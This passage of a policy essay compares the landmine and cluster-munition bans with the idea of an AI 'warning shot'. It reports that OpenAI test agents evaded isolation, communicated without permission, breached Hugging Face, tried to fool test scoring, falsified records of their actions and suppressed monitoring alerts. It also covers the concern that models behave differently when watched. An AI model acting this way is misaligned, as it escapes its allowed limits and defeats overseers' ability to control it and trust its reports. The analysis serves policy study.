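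Human Rights Watch partly attributes the 2025 casualties to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New use contributed in Myanmar and Ukraine, but any future production in Poland or Finland could not have caused any of that year's casualties. *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that a freeze on American aid in February 2025 interrupted the clearance of cluster munition duds in several regions, and that cancelled grants then reduced clearance capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan. If casualties rise in those three countries in 2027, it will also be hard to separate the effect of reduced clearance from that of a weaker treaty.

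The withdrawals could still do harm later. They would first lead to new factories, stockpiles and minefields, and perhaps to more governments leaving. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that membership stood at 162 in November 2026, after Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined.

### Did the evidence lose its force?

The five governments that left the Mine Ban Treaty did not dispute the casualty evidence. Until they left, they voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty and condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. This suggests that fear of invasion outweighed the evidence. Their earlier choices also fit this explanation. Finland, for example, considered mines essential in the 1990s, joined only in 2012, when relations with Russia were calmer, and left after those relations had become much worse.

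The war in Ukraine also gave defence ministries a widely reported example of mines affecting a campaign, which they had lacked in 1996. The ICRC's study of 26 conflicts had found none in which anti-personnel mines played a major role in the outcome. In 2023 deep Russian minefields helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive. It is unclear how much the anti-personnel mines contributed, because the minefields also contained anti-tank mines, and Russian artillery and drones covered them. The invasion was as much a focusing event as the war in Lebanon, but it drew attention to the possible value of mines as well as to their victims.

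Governments had to justify themselves less in 2025 than in the 1990s, when campaigners had made them explain why they needed mines. In 2025 the ministers asked for freedom to use mines in case they needed them later, and their parliaments agreed even though some of their own commanders had seen no current need. About 80,000 people across Europe signed a petition against the withdrawals, but Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor describes the public reaction of governments as "relatively muted". Most of the other treaty members were supporting Ukraine and had little wish to quarrel with its neighbours. The evidence of civilian casualties seems to put less political pressure on governments to stay in the treaty than it once did, even when they still accept that evidence.

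Countries that feared Russia made different decisions about the Mine Ban Treaty. Five of the six European NATO members that share a land border with Russia left the treaty. Norway, which had hosted the final negotiations in 1997, stayed in and joined the states expressing concern about the withdrawals. It may have less use for mines than Finland or Poland because its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north. It had also spent almost thirty years promoting the ban.

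## AI incidents as warning shots: what the comparison supports

Some people who want international limits on AI expect governments to accept them only after a warning shot, meaning an incident serious enough to frighten people but small enough to recover from. They think it would do for AI roughly what the war in Lebanon did for cluster munitions. In July 2026 AI agents run by the American company OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The responses so far are an early test of whether such an incident leads governments to accept limits.

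### Why a warning shot might not be enough

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is a game-theory paper about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It describes the hope that a limited disaster will serve as a "Chernobyl moment", after which the competitors will cooperate and put safety ahead of speed. The paper calls this a common prediction and links it to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

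*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is more cautious. It argues that warning shots are better early, when they are easier to control and leave more time to respond. But attention may not solve a hard problem, and warning shots may become rarer as AI systems become more capable, even if the systems are no safer. A likely reason is that more capable systems could better recognise when people were watching them. This problem did not arise with mines, which injure people just as visibly after twenty years in the ground.

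Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, raises a different doubt in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues that no event will prompt people to act on AGI the way a fire alarm prompts them to leave a building. He starts from an experiment in which smoke enters a room. People who were alone responded 75% of the time, but people in groups often stayed put because nobody else seemed worried. A fire alarm makes leaving socially acceptable, so it moves even people who had already seen smoke.

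*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as an example of a warning shot. A fire alarm, by contrast, would be a milestone that people had agreed beforehand meant AGI was close. AI systems have passed several proposed milestones, such as winning at chess and Go, without persuading most people that AGI is close. A warning shot could therefore happen in public and still fail to act as an alarm, because people disagreed about what it meant. Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires the public and policymakers to learn of it at about the same time, but not to draw the same conclusion from it.

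Competitors might keep racing even if everyone agreed about the danger. The argument in *Strategic Preemption* can be simplified as follows. Let W be the value of building AGI first, S the value of coming second, and D the harm from a disaster, which everyone would suffer. Let p be the chance that a developer's own AGI would be safe, and q the chance that its rival's would be safe.

Leading: pW − (1 − p)D

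Following: qS − (1 − q)D

Leading minus following: pW − qS + (p − q)D

If the developer thinks it and its rival would be equally safe, p − q is zero and D drops out, so a warning shot gives it no reason to slow down, even if the shot makes disaster look ten times worse. If the developer trusts itself more than its rival, with p at 80% and q at 70%, every 100 added to D adds 10 to the advantage of leading, so a warning shot speeds up the race.

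This result depends on the developer's confidence in itself. An incident in its own laboratory might lower p from 80% to 60%, and a larger D would then be a reason to hold back. The calculation also applies to a developer acting alone, while a treaty or law would change the payoffs for all developers. *Strategic Preemption* acknowledges this and says that a severe enough warning shot could work if it led governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

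Smaller incidents have already changed some rules. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits high-profile incidents with policy shifts on AI. Its examples include the pushback against a discriminatory algorithm in the British visa system and a Californian law requiring bots to identify themselves. These were domestic measures on particular uses of AI, and they placed very little burden on the developers of the most advanced systems.

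### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with little human direction, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and mostly from each other. They got around these controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack.

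Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its own customers' data was unaffected. It called the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world" because highly capable agents had taken dangerous actions that no human had directed.

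The incident fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. It was sudden, it suggested greater harm to come, and governments learned of OpenAI's role at the same time as everyone else. It was less clearly rare, since ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta, two other AI developers, then made similar admissions about their own systems.

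People disagreed at once about what the Hugging Face incident showed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had cheated at a task it was given, not "gone rogue". The American congressman Ted Lieu said that it had gone rogue. Hugging Face and METR also differed on the motive. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring it. If the agents were only cheating, better-designed tests might be enough to fix the problem, but if they would ignore limits whenever a task was hard, the problem would extend well beyond testing.

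An OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI now says that some of these early signs should have led it to respond sooner. This resembles Kingdon's observation that officials tend to overlook indicators until something dramatic happens.

### Which responses can be traced to the incident

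A response is good evidence for the warning-shot theory if the people responsible cited the incident and had not already decided to act.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Link to the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Florida sues OpenAI | June | None, since it came first |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft dated 13 July, announced 23 July | Sponsors cited it, but the draft is older than its disclosure |
| OpenAI delays training runs | July and August | OpenAI lists the delay as part of its response |
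| METR investigates | 29 July to 26 August | Direct |
| Fifteen states demand transparency from OpenAI | After the disclosure | They cite the incident |
| California investigates OpenAI, then sues | September to 16 November | Direct |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the easiest to misread as a response to the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced it in the House. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. The announcement, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), names the break-in as a problem the bill addresses. But Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft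 is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also fits the incident poorly. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of that test, but a bill written in response to the break-in would probably have settled the point. The incident did give the sponsors an argument for urgency. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu says that Congress must act this year because advanced models are already hacking other companies. Kingdon's model predicts this sequence, in which a solution is developed first and later attached to a problem.

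California's response is more strongly linked to the incident. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into it and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His lawsuit of 16 November accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its safety practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

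The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents it mentions, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, but the orders Bonta wants, which would force OpenAI to change its practices, probably matter more than the fines.

The Florida lawsuit is unrelated to the July break-in. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) dates it to June and describes it as a case about a product that could harm consumers, so a list of "AI lawsuits in 2026" would overstate the July incident's influence. The states' joint demand does cite the incident, but *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) states that OpenAI had "released" the model, when the model mainly responsible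 was for internal research only.

All of these responses are American. Four months is little time for an international response, but Norway announced its negotiation on cluster munitions only three months after the ceasefire in Lebanon. It could move that fast because it had promised before the war to seek a ban. An AI incident would be more likely to produce an international negotiation if some government already wanted one.

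### Incident reports and hospital records

Researchers have collected reports of AI incidents for several years, much as Red Cross surgeons collected records of wounds. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) describes the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public and groups those about the same event under one number. The paper treats the number of publications about an incident as a rough measure of interest in it. That makes the database useful for studying attention but a poor guide to how often AI causes harm.

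Its main bias resembles that of the hospital records, because it misses whatever nobody outside the company hears about. The Californian complaint, as Xinhua summarises it, counts over 80 occasions on which OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in tests. The company had made only 27 such incidents public:

27 / 80 ≈ 34%

The public therefore knew of at most about a third. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and the two counts may use different definitions. Even so, it is a better estimate of what is missing than Coupland's guess that well under a tenth of the wounded reached an ICRC hospital.

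Trends in AI incidents are as hard to interpret as trends in mine casualties were. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses an OECD monitor that recorded about 20 incidents a month in 2018 and many more as general-purpose AI spread. Some of the rise must reflect greater use and more reporting. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how often people used AI, just as mine researchers needed to know how many people lived near a minefield.

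Harm is harder to attribute to AI than to mines, whose injuries a surgeon can usually tell from bullet wounds. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) used ten cases to test rules for deciding which incidents deserve an international response. In one case, a near miss involving toxic substances, nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. In another, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI might have helped to detect the danger, but the paper did not count it as a cause. Governments that disagree about whether AI caused an incident are unlikely to respond to it by agreeing on limits for AI.

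Reporting rules could fill some of the gaps. The European Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents, which PYMNTS described before the July break-in, cover potential as well as actual harm. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report, but it exempts the non-public information they submit from freedom-of-information laws, so journalists and campaigners might learn little even though officials would know more. The surgeons' records had political influence largely because anyone could read the results in a medical journal.

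METR's investigation is the closest AI equivalent to an outside examination of people wounded by landmines or cluster munitions. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. The researchers took no payment, although they used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. There was so much material that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they say these agents are often unreliable.

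METR also acknowledges that its care not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls. The ICRC had accepted a similar limit when it chose not to ask patients whether they were fighters. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. METR wants companies to log incidents and open the worst to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The main weakness of the present arrangement is that companies choose whom to invite, and a legal duty would remove that choice.

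### Safety tests and behaviour in use

The M85 submunition failed about 1% of the time in tests but about 10% of the time at the sites researchers studied in Lebanon, which is a good reason to distrust any safety claim based only on tests. For OpenAI's agents, the test was the more dangerous setting, because the company had left out safeguards that it uses in its products. It reports that using the product's instructions and software in a later experiment cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring for customers, but it is also a test result from the company that sells the product. Establishing how well the safeguards work in ordinary use would require independent evidence from that setting.

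AI tests can also mislead because a model may recognise a test and tamper with the record, whereas an M85 behaves the same whether or not anyone is counting duds. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to fool the scoring system, and METR found that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications of what an agent had done. Running more tests will therefore not necessarily give a better estimate of a model's behaviour.

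Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This supports the concern in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that warnings may become harder to see. But OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so better monitoring could also make more incidents visible.

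### Pauses and the burden of proof

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The pause resembles Norway's moratorium of June 2006, which was to last until its shells passed a test. In both cases the owner of the technology suspended it and kept the right to decide when the results were good enough.

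Norway's November moratorium would end only with an international ban, so Norway had a stake in the treaty talks. OpenAI's pause gives the company no such stake, because it can resume training without any agreement between governments. A pause could still set a precedent if competitors or regulators copied its conditions. OpenAI has said it wants more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model does what its developers intend, before it goes ahead with the large run. It has therefore accepted some burden of proof, but it also decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

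The law mostly leaves the burden of proof with the critics. Bonta has to prove his case in court, and under the AI Kill Switch Act the government would have to determine that an incident had occurred before it could order a shutdown. In the Oslo Process, a state that wanted to keep a type of cluster munition had to justify it to the others. An equivalent rule for AI would bar a company from training or releasing a model until it had convinced someone else that the model was safe.

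Such a rule would be hard to write. Officials can check from a shell's design whether it holds fewer than ten submunitions. Nobody can establish how dangerous an AI model is that way, so the AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. Cost is easy to measure, but a cheaper model might be just as dangerous, as many older cluster munitions were.

### Where the comparison fails

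Mine injuries were numerous, physical and easy to attribute, whereas the harms that most worry supporters of strict AI limits, such as people permanently losing control of very capable systems, have not happened. The break-in, which involved five datasets, is evidence that agents can escape their limits, but a government has to make several further assumptions to conclude that they could cause a catastrophe. Campaigners against mines did not have to make such assumptions, because many people had already lost limbs to mines.

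Governments sometimes restrict a technology because of what it might do, but the two cases here are weak precedents for states giving up something they already value. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies depended on them. Lieu's office reports that the US Commerce Department used an export law, "awkwardly", to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking ability, but this was a national measure against particular models.

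The value of AI is probably the most important difference. Most states that renounced mines in the 1990s had little military use for them, and five of the treaty's members left it when they came to fear Russia more. Campaigners could tell armies that they would lose very little by giving up mines, whereas supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act promise that it will help AI advance faster. Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, called it "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate". If supporters need this argument even for a bill about emergency shutdowns, a treaty that slowed AI development would face much stronger resistance.

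The last difference is who has to take part. If Mozambique's army gives up mines, Mozambican farmers are safer whether or not the United States joins the treaty. The Ottawa and Oslo processes could therefore proceed without the largest military powers and still prevent injuries. Small and medium-sized states could negotiate a treaty on advanced AI the same way, and it might protect their citizens from some domestic uses. But it would not cover the companies building the most capable systems unless the countries where they work also joined, and a serious loss of control over one of those systems could harm people everywhere.

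Only a few companies can currently afford to train such systems, which is an advantage because an agreement would need far fewer members than the Mine Ban Treaty. But those members would include the governments with the most to give up, and the number needed is likely to grow. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July.
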